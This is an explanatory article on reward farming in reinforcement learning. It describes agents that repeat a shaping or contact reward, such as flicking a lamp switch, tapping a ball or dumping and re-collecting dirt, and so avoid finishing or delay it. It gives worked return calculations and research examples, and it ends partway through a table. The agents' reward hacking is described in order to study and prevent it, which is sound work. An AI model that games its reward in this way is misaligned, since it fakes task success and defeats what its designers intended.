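# Farming repeatable rewards: agents that trigger a one-time or contact reward again and again instead of finishing the task

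## What does it mean for an agent to farm a reward?

Reward farming is a failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers often reward the program for an event on the way to a goal, such as touching a ball, pressing a switch or passing a checkpoint. If the program can repeat the event and get the reward every time, it may learn to keep doing so and never reach the goal, or reach it only at the last moment. The word "farming" comes from video games, where players return repeatedly to an easy source of points.

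The standard example is an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner in *Intelligent Agents* (2010), a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its owners measure its performance by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. With a rational agent, Russell and Norvig write, "what you ask for is what you get." The robot can maximize that measure by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor, and cleaning it up again until the shift ends.

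The example first appeared, in a slightly different form, as a footnote in the first edition. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) described a clever agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleans it up. They also explained that someone might choose a measure as poor as the weight of the dirt because it is easier to find out than how clean the floor is, which is what the owner really wants to know.

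In the later edition, they fix this by awarding one point for each clean square of floor at each moment, perhaps with a deduction for electricity and noise. Dumping the dirt now lowers the robot's total score, because a square earns nothing while it is dirty, and cleaning it again only restores the rate at which the robot was earning points before.

The original measure gives an *event reward*, which the agent receives when something happens, in this case when dirt goes into the bag. The repaired measure rewards a state of the world, in this case a clean floor. An agent can often make the same event happen many times by undoing its effect in between, but undoing a rewarded state interrupts the reward. Russell and Norvig conclude that, as a general rule, designers should base a performance measure on what they want in the environment and not on how they think the agent ought to behave.

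That is good advice, and designers break it all the time, mostly for decent reasons. Seeing why takes a little vocabulary.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is whatever makes the choices, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that runs software tools. Everything outside the agent is its environment. At each *step*, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward, which is often zero. An *episode* is one run of the task, from the start state to an end state or a time limit.

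A *policy* is the agent's way of behaving, written as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that it brings in more reward over the whole episode. The usual measure of "more" is the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones marked down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ is the reward on the next, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If γ is small, only the next few rewards matter much, while if it is close to 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as near ones. If γ is exactly 1, the return is the sum of the rewards.

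The standard way to define what an agent earns after the true end of an episode is to treat that end as an *absorbing state*. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, defines this as a state that the agent can never leave and that yields no further reward. An agent that ends the episode by finishing its task therefore gives up whatever it might still have earned.

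There is a second way of writing the same quantity that makes the trouble with event rewards easier to see. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, express the value of a policy, meaning its average return, as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. F(s, a) is the number of times the policy π takes that action in that state, on average, with later occasions discounted. So value is reward times frequency, added up. A policy can raise its value by finding better-paid actions, or by taking the same paid action more often, and the formula treats the two alike. A designer who thinks "one point for touching the ball" has actually written "one point per touch", unless the state somehow records that a touch has already happened.

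Designers reward contact with an object because an agent may otherwise reach the goal too rarely to learn from it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect when an agent has done this, but a learning agent succeeds so seldom that it learns nothing from a reward for success alone. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon.

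A *shaping reward* is an extra reward of this sort, which the designer adds to the task's own reward to speed up learning. The agent trains on R′ = R + F, where R is the reward for the task and F is the addition (not the frequency F used above). *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out the danger that adding F can change which policy is best. The agent receives only the sum of R and F, so it does not treat them as separate rewards with separate purposes.

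Farming is one form of *reward hacking*, which Dharna and colleagues define as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) classifies the dust-dumping vacuum cleaner as reward hacking, along with a racing boat that loops in place for points.

### A lamp and a door

The vacuum cleaner example illustrates the idea well, but we can't calculate with it because it doesn't specify how long it takes to dump a bag of dirt or what a finished job is worth. A smaller example includes these numbers.

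An agent stands at a light switch in a room, and its designer wants it to leave by the only door. The agent will presumably find the door sooner with the light on, so the designer adds a shaping reward for switching it on.

| Feature of the task | Value |
|---|---|
| Lamp at the start | off |
| Switching the lamp on | pays 1, every time |
| Switching the lamp off | pays nothing |
| Switching it on and off again | 2 steps |
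| Distance to the door | 20 steps |
| Going through the door | pays 15 and ends the episode |
| Time limit | 200 steps |
| Discount factor, where it applies | 0.99 |

Switching the lamp on and off again is a *lap*, a full round of actions that brings the agent back to where it can trigger the event again. The designer intends the agent to switch the lamp on once and walk to the door, but other policies are possible under the same rewards. The agent could ignore the lamp and go straight to the door. It could run laps until the time limit. Or it could run laps for most of the episode and leave just in time to reach the door, which would look like a success to anyone who only checked whether it got out.

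Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* with respect to each other if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Here, the designer would rank any policy that leaves promptly above one that stays at the switch. If the rewards in the table rank the switch-flicking policy higher, the agent can exploit them. Whether they rank it higher depends on the size of the rewards, the length of a lap, the walk to the door and the time limit.

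Russell and Norvig fixed the vacuum cleaner by rewarding a state. The same fix in the room would give the agent one point for every step on which the lamp is on. The agent would stop flicking the switch, since it would get nothing while the lamp was off. But it would now have a reason to stand beside the lit lamp for all 200 steps, because going through the door would end this reward too. The vacuum cleaner doesn't have this problem because a clean floor is all its owner wants, and the shift lasts eight hours whatever the robot does. In the room, the lit lamp is only a means to something else, and the agent decides when the episode ends.

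### Three conditions

Farming, then, is repeating a paid event for its payment, without progress on the task. An agent has an incentive to do it when three things are true together:

1. The event earns a payment.
2. The agent can trigger the event again cheaply, in time and in lost reward.
3. Finishing the task ends the payments, or takes up time in which the agent could have collected more of them.

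The lamp clearly meets all of them. The vacuum cleaner does too, though the last one is easy to miss because the robot has no door to go through. Once it has cleaned the whole floor, it has no dirt left to collect, so finishing the job also ends its rewards.

Whether an agent can easily repeat a reward usually depends on the environment, so a designer who reads only the reward function will miss the problem. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a game that rewards the player for picking up items along a path. This seems a sensible way to get the player to follow the path, but if the items reappear after a while, the same reward code encourages the player to stay put and collect them again.

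Farming competes with finishing because going through the lamp room's door ends the episode, and with it the agent's chance to collect more reward from the switch. If the door gave its reward of 15 but left the episode running, with the switch still in reach, the agent would lose only walking time by visiting it, or just a short delay if there were no time limit. Its laps would then waste electricity but do no harm.

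These conditions describe an incentive, but an agent's behaviour does not always match it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world where the task is to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, the agents received a reward for relieving three artificial "needs" that build up over time: to see new views, to pick things up, and to open or close doors. An agent could relieve the second need by dropping the key and picking it up again, and some of the trained agents kept doing so. Metoyer calls this farming and defines it as gaming a positive reward cycle in the world.

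Yet those agents would have done better by finishing the task. Metoyer took nine trained farmers from the setting in which the needs grew fastest and calculated their returns on 200 layouts of the grid. Farming did not, on any layout, beat the best route that solved the task. The farmers' average discounted return was negative, −0.936, because the two needs they neglected kept growing while they farmed the key. Seeing an agent farm therefore doesn't show that farming was its best option. A learning algorithm can settle into a loop that returns less than finishing would, because it found the loop and never properly learned the alternative.

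The same experiment shows that one or two repeats don't necessarily mean anything has gone wrong. At that growth rate, the best solving route among those Metoyer compared included dropping and re-grabbing the key once before reaching the goal on 199 of the 200 layouts. Metoyer labels an agent as farming only if it makes more than five rewarded repeats per episode. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but one seems necessary to distinguish a short detour for a small reward from collecting that reward over and over.

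### What farming is not

When an agent farms a reward, the rewarded event really happens each time, whether that is dirt going into the bag or the lamp coming on. This distinguishes farming from *reward tampering*, which Skalse and colleagues describe as corrupting the process that generates the reward signal, for instance by interfering with sensors or with the memory that stores the reward. In the lamp room, flicking the switch a hundred times is farming, while rewiring the counter to show a hundred is tampering.

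Metoyer built both possibilities into the same grid world. Agents could drop and re-grab the key, and some also had an action that set all three needs to zero at once. These agents received the reward for satisfying the needs without lifting a key or opening a door. Metoyer calls this *wireheading* and keeps it apart from farming throughout. The distinction is useful because a designer can stop farming by changing what the agent is rewarded for, while an agent that controls the reward channel can get around any such change.

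Skalse and colleagues call this border "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too, provided the state captured its effects. One of the test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a borderline case. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, and it earns reward for the number of plants that look watered. If it steps into a cell containing a bucket, all the plants look watered to it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes this as reward gaming, together with a simplified version of the boat race. But it isn't farming as the term is used here, because no plant gets any water and so the event the designer meant to reward never happens.

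An agent can also repeat an action without farming a reward. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner without a location sensor that may keep driving left into the same wall forever. It is stuck, and it gets no reward for hitting the wall.

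## When does repeating an event pay more than finishing the task?

To find out whether the agent in the lamp room should leave, we need the value of two things: a stream of small payments and one large payment that comes later. Ignore the time limit for now. Suppose an event pays b, and the agent can trigger it every k steps, starting at once. The discounted payments are b, bγ^k, bγ^(2k) and so on, each smaller than the last by the same factor, and they add up to

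value of farming forever = b / (1 − γ^k)

If the agent instead collects a final payment R on its nth step, that payment arrives after n − 1 steps of delay:

value of finishing = R · γ^(n−1)

In the lamp room, b is 1, k is 2, R is 15, n is 20 and γ is 0.99. Farming forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²) = 50.25. Going straight to the door is worth 15 × 0.99¹⁹ = 12.39. Switching the lamp on once and then leaving, as the designer planned, is worth 13.27.

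Farming therefore yields much more reward than finishing the task, although one flick of the switch gives only a fifteenth of the door's reward. Walking straight to the door would match farming only if the door's reward were about 60.8 (about 60.2 for the designer's plan). The better choice depends on how 15 compares with all the rewards the agent gives up by leaving, but a designer who sets these rewards probably compares 15 with 1.

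Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call a loop with a positive total reward a "positive circuit". They note that a loop averaging half a point per step, the same rate as the lamp, is worth about 50 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1 and nothing ends the episode early, the loop's value is infinite and exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal.

### Patience and impatience

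A lower discount factor may not solve the problem, because it reduces the value of finishing a task that takes many steps as well as the value of a long stream of repeated rewards.

| Discount factor | Farming forever | Walking to the door for 15 | Door reward needed to match farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.00003 | about 699,000 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.03 | 39.0 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 5.66 | 27.2 |
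| 0.99 | 50.25 | 12.39 | 60.8 |
| 0.999 | 500.25 | 14.72 | 510 |

The reward required at the door is smallest somewhere in the middle of this range of discount factors, and even there 15 isn't enough. With a longer walk, low discount factors would require an even larger reward.

Knox and Stone tested how patience affects agents that learn from human trainers, who press one key to reward the agent and another to punish it. They trained new agents on models of the rewards that 19 people had given in a task where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, using 15 discount factors (γ) for each model. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 of them did. These agents collected more reward than the ones that reached the top.

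One weakness of this test is that the trainers had been teaching an agent that considered only its immediate reward, so they had no reason to worry about loops. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in a small grid world, where each person trained an agent with the discount factor under test and could react to what it did. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 still contained a positive circuit. Very impatient agents did best in this experiment, but that was because people rewarded individual moves along the route, and the lamp room offers no such rewards.

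When finishing carries no bonus, repeating an event can be the better choice even at a fairly low discount factor γ. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) considers an agent that earns a fixed reward whenever it copies an expert's action and nothing otherwise. One step from the end, the agent can copy the last action, earn one more reward and stop, or it can alternate wrong and right moves indefinitely and earn a reward every second step. The loop is at least as good when γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1, which holds for any γ of about 0.618 or more, regardless of the length of the expert's route. Since designers usually set γ close to 1, such an agent nearly always has a reason not to finish.

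Discounting can make an agent loop forever even when no event gives a reward. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give the example of a robot on a line of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, that tries to reach the last one at the lowest cost. Each step costs one more than the number of the cell the robot is in, so the whole trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying in cell 0 costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the robot should make the trip. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying costs 10 in total and the trip costs 11.4, so the optimal robot never leaves. The robot is putting off a cost rather than farming a reward, but a designer would see the same behavior, an agent that makes no progress toward a goal it could reach.

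### Farming first and finishing later

Now bring back the time limit of 200 steps and drop the discounting. The returns are then simple sums.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Go straight to the door | 15 |
| Switch the lamp on once, then go to the door | 16 |
| Flick the switch until time runs out | 100 |
| Flick the switch for 180 steps, then go to the door | 105 |

The best policy is to farm the lamp for as long as possible while leaving enough time to reach the door. The agent collects 90 rewards from the lamp, spends the last 20 steps walking, and receives the door's reward of 15 on the final step. It gives up ten lamp rewards to make the walk, so leaving late is better than never leaving as long as the door's reward is more than 10. Farming and then leaving is still better when the discount factor of 0.99 is restored, with a return of 44.0 compared with 43.5 for farming to the end.

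This agent reaches the door in every episode, so its success rate is 100%, the same as for an agent that follows the designer's plan. Only other measures distinguish the two, because this agent takes 200 steps instead of 21 and switches the lamp on 90 times instead of once.

To time its exit, the agent must observe how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Last Moment problem. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump once for a reward of 1 and land in a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump just before time runs out. An agent that observes the remaining time can learn this plan, but one that doesn't has to treat every moment alike, so its best option is never to jump.

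The same applies to the lamp room. Without a clock, or a memory that lets it count its steps, the agent gets its highest return, 100, by flicking the switch until the end. Adding the remaining time to what it observes would raise its success rate from 0 to 100%, but it would still farm the switch.

Pardo and colleagues also point out that a time limit may be part of the task or may only let the designer restart the agent often during training. In the second case, they recommend that the learning algorithm add an estimate of what the agent would have earned had the episode continued. This is sensible for a robot that should keep walking indefinitely. In the lamp room, however, adding this estimate makes the agent value the switch as though it could keep flicking forever, so the earlier figure of 50.25 applies again even though no episode lasts more than 200 steps.

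Designers often give the agent a small penalty for each step to make it hurry. In the undiscounted lamp room, a lap earns 1 and takes two steps, so farming increases the return as long as the penalty is below 0.5 per step. With a penalty of 0.1, farming and then leaving still returns about 85, against 13.9 for the designer's plan. A penalty of 0.6 stops the farming, because each lap now loses 0.2 while the trip to the door still has a positive return. At 0.8, the trip's return is negative too. If the room had an open window beside the switch, and climbing out also ended the episode, the agent would then get a higher return by leaving through the window than by going to the door.

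Jena and colleagues call this last fault *termination bias*. They tested it in small grid worlds where an episode could also end in failure, for example when the agent stepped in lava or opened the wrong door. Agents that received a negative reward on every step learned poor policies, since any quick ending stopped the losses. A step penalty therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the reward from laps but small enough to keep the real goal worth reaching. A designer who doesn't know about the loop can't calculate the lower bound.

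### Why a bigger final reward helps so little

In the undiscounted room, increasing the reward for reaching the door can't make going straight there the best choice, however large the reward. If the door gives 1,000, going straight there returns 1,000, and farming first returns 1,090. Both totals include the door's reward, so raising it leaves the difference at 90. At most, a larger reward can make an agent that would never leave do so at the last moment.

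Discounting gives the agent a reason to hurry, so a large enough reward for finishing the task makes finishing worth more than repeating the event. The required size depends on the lap length, the distance and the discount factor, and is proportional to the event's reward. In the lamp room, it is about 61 times the event's reward at γ = 0.99 and about 510 times at γ = 0.999. If the agent or, less likely, the designer later finds a faster way to flick the switch, the old figure will be too low.

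A designer can easily misjudge how a small repeated reward compares with the reward for finishing. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a small version of Pacman, in which the player wins by eating all the food before a ghost catches it. The agent received 10 points for winning, lost 10 for losing, and received 1 for each piece of food. After 2,500 training episodes, it won 98.4% of its games. When they added a reward of 1 for every step the agent survived, it won only 12.9%. Ten steps of dodging the ghost now earned as much as winning, and the agent concentrated on dodging until the ghost caught it. The survival reward is given for a state rather than an event, but the same arithmetic applies, with each step counting as one repetition.

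A final reward can also be too large. Georgiev and colleagues analysed a robot that returns to the start each time it reaches the goal and repeats the task forever, aiming to keep its average cost per step low. If the bonus for arriving is too small, the robot may circle in a low-cost area instead of reaching the goal. If the bonus is too large, the robot may switch to a shorter route with a higher cost to collect the bonus more often. They prove that the robot takes the intended route only if the bonus lies between bounds that depend on the lengths and costs of the other routes.

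Changing what happens after the agent finishes can help more than changing the reward for finishing. Suppose the door in the lamp room put the agent straight back at the switch, with the lamp off and the door's reward available again. With the same rewards, the designer's plan would then earn 16 every 21 steps, or 0.76 per step, while farming would still earn 0.5. Knox and Stone tried this with their human trainers by sending the agent back to the start of the grid whenever it reached the goal, and making future rewards count across the restart. The harm from high discount factors largely disappeared, and the agents with γ at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success.

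This works only if the agent can return quickly to the rewarded part of the task. If returning to the switch took more than 11 steps, the designer's plan would yield less than 0.5 reward per step, and the agent would go back to farming.

### Treating a means as an end

The effect of a slow return is the basis of a more general result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function pays for things that are only useful as steps towards a goal. Their example has three states:

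- In the *common state* the agent earns 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε (epsilon) at each step, so it usually spends a long time here.
- In the *instrumental goal* the agent earns −1. It can stay as long as it likes or move on.
- In the *terminal goal* the agent earns a large reward M, and then it returns to the common state.

The episode never ends, rewards are not discounted, and a policy's score is its average reward per step. The best policy always moves on and averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, averaging −1.

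With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average, and the best policy earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer tries to encourage the agent by raising the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 5, a twentieth of M. A full round now earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward stays there forever and does as badly as possible by the true measure.

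A reward of 5 at the instrumental goal is far more than is needed to make staying there better than going round. If the other two rewards stay the same, any reward above εM/(1 + ε), which here is 0.99, is enough. The agent can collect the small reward on every step but the large one only about once in a hundred steps, so the small one needs to be only about a hundredth of the size. Raising M won't help if the designer keeps the small reward at a twentieth of M, because the reward and the threshold grow in proportion. Staying is then better whenever ε is below 1/19.

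Marklund and colleagues describe the designer's mistake as conflating reward with value. The *reward* r of a state is what the agent earns there. Its *value* V* is what the agent can expect to earn from there onwards if it acts as well as possible, measured relative to the best long-run average. With the numbers above, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1 but a value about 97 higher than that of the common state, because the big payment is one step away. A substitute reward function r̂ conflates the two if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

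c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only change the scale and the zero point, which don't affect the ranking of policies. The *degree of conflation* β says how much of the mixture is value. At β = 1, the agent receives the value of each state as if it were the reward.

They prove in Theorem 1 that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, some large M and small ε give every policy that maximizes r̂ a true average reward of −1. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a β of just over 0.02 is enough.

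People seem to make this mistake readily when they write rewards by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a simple grid world. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Of the experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one they intended. They tended to use rewards to rate actions against each other, but the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards. In the paper's extreme case, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for being fed, so the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking.

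Learning the reward from people doesn't avoid the problem. In a common method, people choose between pairs of short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm fits rewards that explain their choices. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards earned within each clip, but they presumably also prefer clips that end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and the algorithm is given unlimited comparisons between single steps that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01.

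They use the example to identify two conditions that should make a task sensitive to this mistake. The first is that some states offer high reward but the agent can't visit them often. The second is that the agent can often visit other states that have high value but a true reward well below average. The lamp room meets both conditions because the door gives its reward once and ends the episode, while the switch is always within reach but is worth nothing in itself to the designer.

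The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for future work, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions, which won't be an exact mixture of reward and value. Their practical evidence comes from Atari agents trained on learned rewards. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the system earned reward for each short success and nothing more once the patient was cured, it would have an incentive to keep the exercises short. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it happening. The three-state example does show that a small side reward can do unlimited relative damage, so keeping the extra rewards small is not a general safeguard.

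### What the agent actually finds

A learning agent doesn't start out knowing which policy is best, and it is likely to find nearby, frequent rewards first.

Zhai and colleagues measured this effect for *value iteration*, a method that starts every state at a value of zero and then updates all the values in repeated sweeps. Each sweep spreads the effect of a reward one step further back. In one of their grids, the goal was eight steps from the start. With a reward only at the goal, the method needed eight sweeps to find a successful policy. With two rewarded checkpoints on the way, it needed three. The checkpoints do no harm in that grid because the agent can pass each one only once.

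In the lamp room, value iteration takes one sweep for the switch's reward to affect the values at the switch, and 20 sweeps for the door's reward to do so. Suppose the door's reward is 100, which is enough to make leaving the best policy at γ = 0.99. For the first 19 sweeps, an agent acting on these values would still flick the lamp. Value iteration eventually finds the better policy because it updates every state, whether or not the agent visits it. Most practical algorithms learn mainly from the states the agent visits, and an agent that keeps flicking the lamp doesn't reach the door.

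Knox and Stone saw this in the version of their grid world that restarts at the goal. The agents took a median of 70 steps to first reach the goal when updates covered all states, and 250 when updates were concentrated on states near the agent. Knox and Stone suspect that because trainers gave mostly positive rewards, and unvisited states kept their initial value of zero, the agent valued familiar states more than unfamiliar ones and kept returning to them. It would have had to reach the goal to learn its value. Metoyer's key-dropping agents, which would have earned more by finishing, were perhaps stuck for a similar reason.

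Even when looping earns the most reward, an agent may finish the task until it discovers a loop. When Knox and Stone trained agents in the hill-climbing task with γ at 1, the agents often performed well at first, for a period that varied with the reward model. Then they discovered a loop, and their performance quickly fell to the worst possible level. A designer who tested the agents early would have seen them reach the top of the hill and missed that the rewards already favoured looping.

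## How does a contact reward, or a payment meant to be made once, come to be paid many times?

Rewards for a robot's touch are harder to count than those in the lamp room, where the agent gets 1 each time it switches the lamp on. A physics simulator calculates the forces between objects many times a second. One piece of code uses those forces to check for contact, and another converts the result into reward. Depending on how the programmer wrote that code, what a person would call one touch can produce one reward or hundreds.

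### Leaning and tapping

NVIDIA's *PxPairFlag*, a documentation page for the physics engine PhysX, lists the events that the engine can report about two objects, including the start of contact, continued contact, and separation. A designer who wants to reward contact has to choose which of these events triggers the reward.

If the robot earns a point on every step of contact, it does best by leaning on the object continuously. If it earns a point only when a contact begins, it does better by repeatedly letting go and touching the object again. If letting go and touching each take one step, then over 200 steps the robot collects 200 points by leaning under the first rule and 100 by tapping under the second. Rewarding only new contacts therefore halves the reward, but the robot can still farm the object by tapping it.

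Rewarding contact on every step makes sense when the robot is supposed to hold on. In *GOTT* (2026), a robot hand earns a reward on each step for touching an object with its thumb, and another if a second finger is touching the object at the same time. With a weight of 4 on contact, a full grasp earns 8 per step, even if the object stays on the table. But the hand also earns a reward for lifting, which it can collect only while grasping. Lifting doesn't interrupt the contact reward, so the hand gains nothing by delaying the lift.

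The code also has to specify the right kind of contact. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that wrote and revised the rewards for a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a box with both hands. At one stage, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its torso on it. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the box by the weaker of the two hands' contact readings, so pushing without both hands earned nothing. The leaning humanoid wasn't farming, because the box did reach its destination. Its success rate was 100%, but it scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instructions. Further revisions raised that score to 0.68.

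According to NVIDIA, PhysX sends no contact reports while touching objects are "sleeping", meaning the engine has stopped simulating them because they are at rest. If the reward depended on those reports, a robot leaning perfectly still would stop receiving it, and could start receiving it again by wriggling. The ready-made sensor described in NVIDIA's *Contact sensor* avoids this problem by providing contact data even when the engine stops sending it.

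### One touch that counts as several

Rewarding only new contacts creates another difficulty, which engineers call *chatter*: a single physical touch registers as several. Imagine that a robot presses its hand on a table for a moment, and the simulator calculates these forces, in newtons, on eight successive steps:

0, 1.4, 0.7, 1.2, 0.6, 1.1, 0.1, 0

The number of contacts depends on the rule.

| Rule for contact | Steps in contact | New contacts |
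|---|---|---|
| Force above 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Force above 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Starts above 1, ends below 0.3 | 5 | 1 |

A designer might choose the second rule to ignore light brushes, but that rule counts this touch as three because the force keeps crossing the threshold. The first rule counts it correctly, but it would also count the faintest brush, and it would still register repeated contacts if the hand bounced clear of the table. The simulator Genesis uses the first rule by default. Its *Contact sensors* gives a threshold of 0.0, so any positive reading registers as contact.

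The third rule uses separate force thresholds for starting and ending a contact, so small changes in force between the two have no effect. Another solution requires a minimum time between contacts. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor*, part of a toolkit for training simulated robots, the sensor has a single force threshold and timers for how long each part of the robot has been in contact or in the air. One function finds contacts that have just begun. With a threshold of 1 newton, it would find three in the example above. But the sensor also records how long each part was last in the air, so a designer can ignore any contact that follows too short a gap.

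A designer can also require the contact to last. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated human arm to press buttons and point at targets. A press counted only if it was forceful enough, and the arm had to keep its fingertip inside a target for half a second.

NVIDIA warns that a fast object might bounce on and off another several times in one simulation step, and PhysX has a setting that reports each of these collisions. If the reward code adds a point for every report, the agent can earn several points in one step. Code that checks for contact once per step can't overcount in this way, but it may miss a touch that begins and ends between checks.

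All these measures deal with accidental repeats, but a robot that lifts its hand well clear of the table, waits and presses down again still makes a new contact under any of them. Requiring a longer gap between contacts makes each repeat slower, which reduces the return from farming but doesn't prevent it.

### The robot that stayed beside the ball

The best-known example of farming a contact reward is a soccer-playing robot that earned reward for touching the ball. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), it learned to stand next to the ball and "rapidly vibrate". Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), add that the robot never tried to score because the rewards for touching the ball added up to more than the reward for a goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same behaviour as a possibility, with the agent alternating between touching and not touching the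 ball in a two-step loop like the one with the switch in the lamp room.

The story of the vibrating player goes back to the 1999 paper on shaping rewards by Ng, Harada and Russell, who attributed it to David Andre and Astro Teller's work on robot soccer. But *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) does not mention a vibrating player. It describes a simulated team produced by evolution, in which a computer generated many teams of programs, tested them in matches, and made new teams by altering and recombining the existing ones.

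Their scoring system gave credit for kicking the ball but limited how much a team could earn. The kicking score ran from 0 to 1 for a whole game, and they scaled it down by a factor of 100, while each goal was worth a full point. They weighted all the items so that each counted for more than all the less important ones combined. Once a team learned to score goals, they write, the lesser items had no "appreciable effect" on its total.

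A player that vibrated beside the ball would have gained almost nothing under this system. Perhaps Andre and Teller designed it after seeing an earlier team do that, but they don't say so. The retellings also leave out the size of the rewards and how often the robot touched the ball. The story is best treated as an anecdote, but it is believable because a robot can keep increasing its total reward by touching the ball repeatedly whenever touch rewards are uncapped.

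Later soccer projects have rewarded contact in ways that are harder to farm. In *Kick-motion Training with DQN in AI Soccer Environment* (2022), the robot loses 0.1 on every step until it touches the ball, and after that this part of the reward is zero. An episode lasts 40 steps, so the robot can save at most 4 points by touching the ball early, and further touches add nothing. In *Diversity is Strength* (2023), a team earns 0.2 for gaining possession and loses 0.2 for losing it, so giving the ball away and winning it back adds nothing before discounting.

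Other robots need to make contact repeatedly, so their designers restrict which contacts earn reward:

- In *TACTFUL* (2026), a robot explores a confined tray by touch, and the contact reward favours touches in new places.
- In *Learning to Act Through Contact* (2025), a robot earns reward for contact while it should be holding on to something, and for the absence of contact while it should be letting go.
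- In *DexDrummer* (2026), a drumming robot earns its reward for hitting the drum only if it does so at the right time in the music.

Under the drummer's rule, a robot that hit the drum constantly would also hit it at all the right times, so the designer must give it some other reason to stay quiet in between.

*CRoSS* (2026) has the simplest way to prevent a second reward. A wheeled robot earns 10 for touching an object it is supposed to push and loses 10 for touching one it isn't, and either touch ends the episode.

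### A goal that keeps paying

If reaching the goal doesn't end the episode, an agent can farm even the final reward. Suppose the agent in the lamp room could go through the door, step back inside and go through again, earning 15 each time. It would first earn the reward on step 20 and could then earn it on every second step up to step 200. It would collect the reward 91 times, for a total of 1,365, compared with 105 for the best policy when the door ends the episode. The agent wouldn't switch on the lamp first, because the step that takes would leave time for one fewer trip through the door.

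Now suppose the agent received a reward of 15 on every step it spent outside. It could collect this reward 181 times, for a total of 2,715, by walking straight to the door and staying outside. That is much closer to what the designer wants than going in and out repeatedly. Rewarding every step of contact was a problem because it encouraged the robot to lean on the ball when the designer wanted it to do something else next, but an agent that has reached its final goal has nothing else to do.

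*Learning Controlled Separation of Small Objects Between Two Fingers* (2026) uses a contact reward. A robot holding several pellets has to drop them until the desired number is left, and it earns a small reward whenever it has that number in contact with its forefinger. It earns more if it reaches that number sooner. The episode ends if it drops too many, because it can't pick them up again.

A designer can't tell from the reward formula alone how often the agent will earn the reward. Selder and colleagues used the same formula in several tasks, giving the simulated arm a bonus of 1, multiplied by a weight, whenever it reached a "goal state".

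| Task | What happens after the arm reaches a goal state | Most bonuses per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a key | The episode ends | 1 |
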